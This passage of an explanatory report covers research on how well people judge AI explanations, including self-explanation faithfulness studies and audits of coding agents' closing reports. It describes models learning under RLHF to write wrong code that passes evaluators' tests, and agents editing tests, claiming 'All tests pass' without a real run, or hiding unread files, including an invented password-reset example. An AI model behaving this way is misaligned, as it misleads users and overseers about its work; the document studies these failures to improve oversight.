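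A more recent experiment suggests that a medium length is best, but its evidence is weaker. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people 15 critical-thinking problems, each with a GPT-5 answer of 42 to 150 words. The researchers had changed the conclusions of seven answers so that they no longer followed from the reasoning. People recognised an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when the text was short (95% interval 13–42%), 54% when it was medium (36–71%) and 31% when it was long (17–49%). These intervals are wide, and each length had only two or three wrong texts on average, so one obvious mistake could have produced the higher figure for medium texts.

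More worryingly, many people accepted a conclusion that contradicted the steps above it. Some noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". As in the question about Brazil, readers can use a contradiction as a warning only if they compare the parts of the text.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also used their existing data to examine what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" only when its own confidence was low, and "I am sure" only when it was high. They had varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, so they could select the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

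However, participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that the model is unsure is more useful to someone who can search the web or ask a colleague.

Wording that expresses uncertainty has to come from a real measurement of the model's confidence. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Asking a model to hedge can make it invent a reason for doubt. It is safer to display the measured confidence separately and include in the explanation only doubts that have a basis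 in the problem.

### Missing steps and confident wording

People may find it particularly hard to notice when an explanation leaves something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, with a short description and a model's judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The model's step-by-step explanation was either sound or had one planted flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the published rates, which measures how well participants told each kind of flawed explanation from a sound one.

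| Explanation | Said it contained an error | Trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 | |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Invented detail (hallucination) | 66.3% | 2.22 | 1.4 |
| Missing step (omission) | 39.4% | 2.86 | 0.7 |

Contradictions and invented details are visible in the text, but readers can notice a missing step only if they already know what the argument needs. People who missed a flaw of any kind trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who had read a sound explanation.

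Omissions matter most when an explanation is long and looks complete. A page about the gym contract could quote the notice clause, count the months correctly and explain the renewal, yet leave out that the user signed on 12 October. Every sentence would be true, and a reader who confirmed each one might feel they had checked the answer without seeing the only fact that could overturn it. Park and colleagues didn't vary length, so the claim about long explanations is an inference from their results and those on length.

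The figure for omissions may overstate how careless readers were. The questions were moral ones with no firm right answer, and some readers may have accepted the text because they thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

Confident wording ("definitely", "without doubt") also made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 40.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording, while average trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people examined the reasoning less. But these three rates average 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw, so they seem to include the sound explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less likely to report errors in any explanation, without making them worse at telling flawed explanations from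 sound ones. However, the effect was strongest for omissions, which fits the researchers' interpretation better.

Language models asked to find the flaws also had difficulty with omissions, but the wording of the request made a large difference. When asked generally about errors, a model found 31% of them. When the request described the kinds of error to look for, it found 79%, with the same 20% false alarm rate. When asked only about omissions, it found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound texts. Editors might also do better by asking what is missing, though nobody in this study tested that with people.

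### Why training can favour persuasive text

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare or score answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct can only reward it for seeming correct.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose raters either approve or reject each answer, and let $q$ be the share of answers that are right. Using the acceptance rates and discrimination defined earlier, the share they approve is

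$$A=q\,a_R+(1-q)\,a_W=a_W+qD$$

If raters accept right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones ($D$ = 20 points), a model that is right 5 points more often raises its approval rate by only 1 point. If it instead writes more convincingly, so that raters accept both right and wrong answers 5 points more often, its approval rate rises by 5 points. If $D$ is zero, being right more often does not raise approval.

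Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could explain why models sound surer than their internal probabilities warrant, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They also offer a hypothesis that doesn't involve raters, which is that once a model has chosen an answer, it may continue with text that fits that answer. In their experiments, the models wrote the explanation after choosing the answer. The researchers didn't test either hypothesis.

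In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately people judged a model's output before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). On programming tasks, the trained models learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed all the tests the human evaluators devised. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. The researchers used ordinary training methods and did not intend to make the models misleading.

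That experiment used models from 2024. Reasoning models also learn from answers that a program checks, which removes much of the incentive to make a wrong answer look right, but many questions have no answer that a program can check. People's judgment is also still unreliable. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found that users' trust didn't always match the quality of the responses. Some users ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic. The prover training described earlier is one remedy, because it rewards a convincing solution only if the answer is right.

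### How to recognise an explanation that only reassures

An editor can often recognise an empty explanation by attaching it to a different answer. Take this invented reply to someone whose website went down:

> The outage came from the database. I examined the logs in detail, weighed several possible causes and compared the timing of events. The evidence clearly points to the database, which fits the problems your users reported.

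"Network" could replace "database" in that explanation without any other change. By contrast, the sentence "The database stopped accepting connections at 14:02, one minute before the first page failed, and the network monitor recorded no lost traffic" wouldn't support the network as the cause, and the user can look up both facts.

Several other signs are easy to check:

- The reason repeats the conclusion, as in "this is the best option because it suits your needs best".
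- The text describes the work done ("reviewed carefully", "considered all the factors") but doesn't report what the work found.
- Words such as "clearly" and "definitely" can come out without removing any evidence.
- Most sentences could be false without affecting the answer. If an editor deletes those and two lines remain, the explanation was two lines long.
- The text gives no circumstance in which the answer would be wrong, or gives the same one every time. "Consult a professional" at the end of every reply tells the user nothing about this one.

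To catch omissions, the editor should list what the answer depends on before reading the explanation. For the gym contract, the list would include the start of the term, its length, the notice period and how to give notice. If the explanation leaves out anything on the list, there should be a reason. Making the list is harder after reading a fluent explanation, because the editor tends to list what it already mentions.

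An editor can also take answers already marked right or wrong and count how often a phrase such as "I have verified this" appears in each group. If it is about equally common in both, the developer should remove it. An editor can use the same count to check whether users should pay attention to "I'm not sure".

These checks find text that can't help the user, but they don't show that the rest is true. A model could have invented the time 14:02, so someone still has to check it against the log.

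## Testing whether a model's account of itself is true

A user who doubts that the database failed at 14:02 can check the log. But if the user asks the model "why did you blame the database?", the reply is a process account, and no log shows whether it is true. As the addition example showed, such a reply can describe a correct way to do the arithmetic and still misdescribe what the network did. A true account should help users predict how the model will answer when the question changes, and they can check this even though they can't look inside the network.

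### From an account to a prediction

Take the earlier example of a supplier that a model rejected because of late deliveries, and suppose the question was whether to renew its contract. A test of counterfactual simulatability would go as follows:

1. The researcher changes the input, for example by making every delivery punctual and leaving the rest alone. The changed input is called a counterfactual.
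2. An observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the model's new answer.
3. The observer reads the model's explanation and predicts again.
4. The researcher runs the model on the changed question and compares both predictions with its actual answer.

The observer can be a person or another model, and has to predict the model's answer, even if it seems wrong. The first prediction matters because observers can often guess the answer without help. For example, anyone might expect punctual deliveries to improve a supplier's chances.

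Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible, and call the result normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers predict correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33, which means the explanation removed a third of their errors. A gain of 1 means observers predict perfectly with the explanation, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative gain means it made their predictions worse.

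An account can score well at predicting a model's answers without describing how the model computes them. For example, the schoolbook method of carrying would correctly predict the model's answer to 36 + 58, although the network doesn't use that method.

### Eighteen models on structured questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions came from public tables of data and required the models to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. One set consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. The study used 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions. For the tables, the changed question used another row of the same table that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five language models served as observers.

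Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy on average. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 34.7%. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also small. Explanations from larger Qwen models helped more than those from smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

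Most of this gain came from reasons that another capable model could also have given, so it doesn't depend on a model knowing anything special about itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across all five families, the replacements provided about 88% to 95% of the gain. The models' own explanations were still consistently better, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge.

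Explanations also made observers less likely to predict a change when the model's answer stayed the same. Observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of these cases without the explanation, depending on the observer, and in 12% to 20% with it. Any text that persuades observers to stick with the original answer would help in these cases, so anyone repeating the test should also score an observer who always predicts no change.

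Observers that were more accurate to begin with gained less. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of about 23%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of about 34%.

The test also doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right. Explanations helped observers slightly more when the model had reported high confidence than when it had reported medium confidence, but its answers were right 57% of the time at high confidence and 58% at medium. A doctor could learn from such an explanation what the model will conclude about the next patient, even if the model is wrong about both patients.

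### A principle that failed when the sexes changed

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model (7.7% for GPT-5.2). The label is too strong for some of them, because the definition also covers cases where the observers would have been wrong without the explanation.

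In one test, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the four men, contrary to the principle it had cited.

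An observer who believed the stated principle would have expected the car to go straight again. A preference for sparing women fits both answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. But each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected any single pair of answers. To measure the overall effect of chance, the researchers had two open models answer many times. By their estimate, randomness accounted for roughly a third of Qwen3-32B's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma 3 27B's.

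Of the seven sets, dilemmas had the lowest average gain, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have done better without its explanations.

Explanations could also leave out a factor that mattered. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its estimate of a person's income when race and marital status changed, but its explanation had mentioned neither. But across the income questions, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same.

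### Explanations against reasoning traces

In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues report giving observers the reasoning trace in place of the explanation written for users. They used the six Qwen 3 models, whose full traces are available. Both texts helped the observers, but the explanations consistently helped more. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135.

For this purpose, the short explanation that named the deciding factors was more useful than the longer trace in which they were scattered, even though the trace was part of the model's input when it answered. The researchers suggest two reasons. The models had been asked to name the important factors only in the explanation, and the observers may have struggled to find them in the trace.

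The comparison covers one family of models and uses language models as observers. The questions also needed little reasoning, since extra reasoning effort barely changed accuracy. The trace might do better on long calculations, where the model uses its written steps to reach the answer.

### Odd behaviour in real conversations

The evidence is much less encouraging for open conversation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE to look for and investigate unexpected behaviour. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most from real chatbot conversations. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks an odd behaviour in the responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

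In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that calculated its result as follows:

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

`randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. The result is therefore from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The table shows how often it got the range wrong after various edits.

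| Edit to the prompt | Range wrong |
|---|---|
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| None | 87% |
| Comment added to explain what the two parameters do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |
| Renamed `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Renamed `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
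| Renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |

The names "min" and "max" evidently misled Gemma, mainly when they appeared together. It worked through each step of the formula correctly, then summarised the result as if "min" and "max" were the limits. The rest of the script did not contribute to the error.

The investigator's written conclusions are less reliable than its measurements. It rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful, even though asking Gemma to find bugs had halved the error rate. That request may instead have made Gemma read more closely, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such conclusions as established, and they score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

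In one test, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each had to explain their own odd behaviour. Five observer models, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change that behaviour. Their predictions were no more accurate with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

The researchers also trained both models on tens of thousands of CHIVE's explanations. Afterwards, the models' explanations improved the weakest observers' predictions but worsened those of the strongest. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, as if they had run the experiments, and these claims were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict fairly well from the conversation, so believing the claims was more likely to make their predictions worse.

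Training the models only to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour worked better, and they improved on new conversations too. But in a further test with two small models, one model, trained on data about the other, predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning how the model tends to behave, which another model can also learn.

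### Why the results differ

The choice of models doesn't explain the contrast, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had a normalised gain of 29.2% on the structured questions but gave no uplift on the odd behaviour. It wrote a reasoning trace only in the first study, but Mayne and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning made little difference to explanations from two commercial models.

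The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. A heart disease question lists about a dozen features, and the explanation mostly has to indicate which ones counted and in which direction. An observer can apply this to the next patient. In an open conversation, the cause might be a parameter name or one odd phrase among thousands of words. Many of the behaviours are also mistakes, and a model that noticed a name was misleading might not have made the mistake.

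The studies also chose their changed questions differently. Mayne and colleagues used nearby rows of real data so that the changes would be plausible. They criticise an earlier method for producing a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Karvonen and colleagues selected surprising behaviour, then tested edits that an investigator thought might change it, including some that turned out not to. This is a harder test, and it leaves out the many ordinary answers for which a model's account may be adequate.

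One result suggests that the gains are smaller when the data isn't in tables. When Mayne and colleagues applied their method to short written scenarios about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. But the smaller gains may be due to the subject rather than the format, since the models' explanations were also poor on moral dilemmas.

For now, a model's explanation of a routine decision based on a few listed facts deserves some weight, but its explanation of a strange mistake in a long conversation is better treated as a guess.

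### People as observers

Both studies used language models to make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked 28 volunteers, all university students. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

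The explanations raised people's confidence that they understood the model from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but the accuracy of their predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is a normalised gain of about 5%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

According to the volunteers' comments, explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't addressed. Sometimes an explanation led a volunteer to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

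Hong and Roth found much larger gains when language models made the predictions, averaging about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. Unlike the volunteers, these models could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong prediction. In one typical comparison, explanations raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy from 48% to 81%, mainly because it attempted 91% of the predictions instead of 57%. On the predictions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

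On the questions that people had also answered, a language model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time. So gains measured with language models, including those reported by Mayne and colleagues, may not apply to users.

### Written reasons and measured influences

An explanation can also come from a program that changes parts of the model's input, records how the output changes, and reports which parts had the most influence. This method is called feature attribution. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares feature attribution with reasons that models wrote themselves.

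Three small models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The attributions were put into plain sentences, for example that the model had relied mainly on a certain sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

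| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

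The steps in the first row are a chain of thought in the older sense, written because the prompt asked for them. They improved predictions the most, but much of what they provided was information about the passage. Llama's steps added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. Sometimes the steps nearly revealed the answer. In one example, the model wrote in its steps that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and GPT-5-mini had to predict the model's answer to a question about when that office was founded.

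Reasons written after the answer added little, though they are the closest to what a user gets by asking "why did you say that?" Naming the most influential sentence added far more, but rewriting that attribution in more fluent English removed most of its value. This is another reason not to judge an explanation by how well it reads.

### Changing the reason and asking again

The attribution program worked by altering the input and watching the answer. A user can do a small version of this by hand. In the supplier example, it would go like this:

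1. Ask the model which facts decided its answer, and what change to them would reverse it. "Late deliveries" is hard to test, but "I would have recommended renewal if no more than one delivery in 20 had been late" is easy.

2. Open a new conversation and paste in the original request with only that fact changed. If the product remembers earlier conversations, turn that feature off. In the old conversation, the first answer and its explanation would still be part of the input and could influence the new answer.

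3. Run the original request again as well, and repeat both versions at least three times. If the model advises against renewal all three times with late deliveries and for it all three times without them, the split is unlikely to be luck. Six answers, half of them for renewal, would fall into that pattern by chance one time in 20. With five runs of each version, it would be one time in 252.

4. Change something that the model didn't mention but that might have mattered, such as the supplier's name or the order of the options.

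Changing the prompt can reveal influences that the model's account doesn't mention. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning trace it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

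Asking the model whether its answer would have been different isn't enough. In one test, the user offered an opinion before the model answered, and Karvonen and colleagues asked the model whether its answer would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes and Qwen3.5-397B always said no, whether or not the opinion had made a difference.

If removing the late deliveries changes the answer, they mattered in this case, though other facts may have mattered too. If the answer stays the same, the account may be false, or the model may have had a second sufficient reason. For example, a model that would reject the supplier for its prices alone will still reject it when the deliveries are on time. The user can check this by changing the prices, first separately and then together with the deliveries.

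Some answers are so unstable that any edit can alter them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. A user can check for this by also making a change that shouldn't matter, such as rephrasing a sentence. If the rephrasing reverses the advice as often as removing the late deliveries does, the model had no stable reason to report.

For one answer of little importance, testing the model's explanation takes more work than checking the answer itself. Someone who needs the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` can run the function a few hundred times instead. The test is worth the effort when the model will make the same kind of decision repeatedly. A company can automate it, and a complete CHIVE investigation of one behaviour costs about one or two dollars.

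The test requires a fact that the user can change. If a model says it answered cautiously because it suspected it was being evaluated, the prompt may contain no sentence to remove, and the user has no simple way to check the claim.

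## Reporting to the user on a long task done by an agent

An agent is a language model in a program that lets it use tools, for example to edit files, run commands or operate a web browser. Many of the model's claims about itself concern things it did, such as running a test or sending an email. The program can log each tool use, so a user can check these claims more easily than a claim about whether the model suspected it was being evaluated. But an agent that works for hours can leave hundreds of log entries, and many users read little more than its final message.

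### What each part of the record can establish

| Part | Where it comes from | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model | What text the model had written before it acted |
| Plan and running commentary | The model | What the model stated it would do |
| Tool call | The model writes it and the program logs it | That the agent gave this command |
| Tool result | The tool | What happened when the command ran |
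| Closing report | The model | What the model claims to have done |

A logged command shows that the agent tried something, but the user needs the result to know whether it worked. Even a result of "14 passed" shows only that 14 tests passed on the code at that moment. The agent may have changed the code since, or changed the tests to make them pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a 2026 study, describes a database task in which two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete". Its code skipped a required step for some tables, and neither test covered those tables.

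An agent can also carry out an action in the wrong place. In another case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a new branch (a separate line of work on the code) and reported "Done", but the user's request concerned a different branch. The log recorded the upload correctly, so a reader could see the mistake only by comparing the log with the request.

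Some displays mix logged actions with the agent's descriptions of them. Those descriptions are claims that can be wrong, even when the product displays them in a log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who read in the on-screen log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

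### Plans, actions and reports compared

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' plans and closing reports with their logged actions in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, with 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 82.9% of the sessions. A language model extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agents' text. The researchers then sorted the steps, claims and logged actions into the same six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands.

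On average, a closing report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. The researchers describe this as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions.

Both figures mainly reflect how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a report of that length could cover at most 7% of the log. The second score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of claims and actions, so four accurate claims would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, which is close to the actual median of 0.14.

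Users don't want a closing report with 59 items, so an omission matters only if the user needed to know what was left out. The study didn't measure that. Reports left out slightly more (1.6 percentage points) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, although the paper's abstract says there was no such relationship.

The comparison with plans covers the 2,646 sessions in which the researchers found both a plan and logged actions. They measured how far the agent departed from its plan as

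$$\text{Div}=1-\frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

Here $P$ is the sequence of planned steps, $L$ is the log, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a fix and run the tests, but the log shows read, write, read, write. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so the divergence is one third. The average divergence in the study was 0.36, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

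That last figure is approximate. When the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, they found 33 that the agent hadn't stated, so some of the "abandoned" steps may never have been in the plan. On the other hand, a planned edit to one file counted as done if the agent edited another file instead.

Abandoning a step isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that finds the bug somewhere unexpected should change course. Divergence didn't predict whether developers later changed the agent's code. The odds ratio was 1.00, but the 95% interval, from 0.74 to 1.35, is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

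To find out whether reports $R$ resembled the plan or the log more closely, the researchers calculated

$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)-\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

If the agent in the example reports that it fixed the file and the tests pass, the report implies two steps, write and run. Both are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the score is (2 − 1) / 2, or 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Scores were positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and the median was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan. But the score rose by 0.77 for each full point of divergence between plan and log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports match the log closely when agents keep to their plans and move closer to the plan when they don't.

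Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The score then can't be positive, whatever the agent writes. As divergence increases, positive scores become possible. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove this effect. They could estimate its size by randomly swapping reports between sessions and measuring how much of the relationship remained. Until someone does this, the drift towards the plan is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the numbers.

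### Claims without an action behind them

In one case, an agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands it had run searched the text of the test files. In another, an agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but it had only inspected earlier work.

The study can't show how common unsupported claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them, but they drew the 99 from claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify. The language model they used to judge such claims at scale agreed with the hand check only 56% of the time and usually erred in the agent's favour, so they rightly drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

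*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports results from tasks in which agents had to review a number of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. Most of these incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model) were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. A program can find the unread files by comparing a log of opened files with the list of required ones, without reading anything the agent wrote.

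### How people use the record

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent at work or read its reasoning closely. When they reviewed the result, many spot-checked it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or assumed the agent had followed a plan they had approved. One said, "I just look at the plan". Agents often abandon planned steps, so an approved plan is weak evidence of what the agent did.

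Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, and most gave agents small tasks, which are easier to review than hours of work. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, also found that only 20% logged or audited agents' actions, and that 69% agreed line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produced.

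A better display might help people who do look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web. In the first, participants found the record long and repetitive and missed small errors that mattered. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

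The second study compared three summaries of the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They saw each summary with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain the differences. The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which can be true even when the agent carried out a step badly.

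In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this interface with the ordinary one. Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 (77.1%) with the new interface and 35 (72.9%) with the ordinary one. The new interface was meant to help them find errors, but the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

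When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 before. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64). The researchers had marked requirements as met whenever the agent claimed to have met them, even wrongly, and they suspect the green check marks were partly responsible for the higher confidence. With so few judgments, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

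Preventing a bad action may be easier than getting a user to notice it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. A closing report comes even later, after the agent has finished, so an agent should ask about an important choice before it acts, especially if the action is irreversible.

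In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes defective. Participants readily identified defects that made a check fail, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, even though they were highly confident. An agent that reports "all tests pass" when a check failed or is missing therefore removes the signal most likely to make the reader look further.

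### A closing report, rewritten

The following example is invented. A user asks a coding agent to limit password-reset emails to five per hour for each account. These are the important entries in its log:

| Entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Edited `reset.py` to add the limit | Saved |
| 31 | Ran all the tests | 212 passed, 2 failed |
| 38 | Edited a test in `test_reset.py` | Saved |
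| 41 | Ran only the tests in `test_reset.py` | 14 passed |
| 44 | Edited `reset.py` again | Saved |

The agent's closing report is:

> Password-reset emails are now limited to five per hour for each account. I updated the code and tests and reviewed the edge cases. All tests pass, and the change is ready to merge.

A better report would be:

> Before you merge this, could you decide whether the limit should also apply when support staff send a reset email for a customer? It currently does, so a test that checks whether staff can send a sixth email fails (entry 31). I added the limit of five emails per hour for each account (entry 12). When I last ran all the tests, 212 passed and 2 failed (entry 31). One was the staff test. The other checked that any user could get a sixth email, which contradicts your request, so I changed it (entry 38). The 14 tests in that file then passed (entry 41).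 I haven't run any tests since my last edit, which reworded the message that blocked users see (entry 44). I also haven't tried sending real emails, because the test system has no mail server.

The agent based "All tests pass" on a run of 14 of the 214 tests. The staff test had failed, the agent had never fixed the cause, and the code had changed since the last run. The new version starts with the question about staff, because only the user can answer it and the answer may require more work. Each entry number should link to the log, so the user can check a claim without searching the log.

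The report should also list any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a folder or overwriting the shared copy of the code. This wouldn't add much text. In the sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 1,148 logged actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, or about one for every five sessions.

Some of these gaps shouldn't be left for the user. The agent could have rerun all the tests after its last edit, which is better than admitting that it didn't. The program that runs the agent could do this automatically and add the result to the report. It could also flag any claim about tests unless the log contains a suitable test run after the last edit. A link alone isn't enough, because an agent could cite a search through the test files as if it were a test run.

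None of these studies tested a report in this form. The linked checklist in Magentic-UI also connected claims to the record, but it didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Unlike the checklist, the rewritten report states failures and missing checks, and the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that this would prompt closer inspection. A company could test this by giving developers both kinds of report on changes with known defects and counting how many defective changes they approve.
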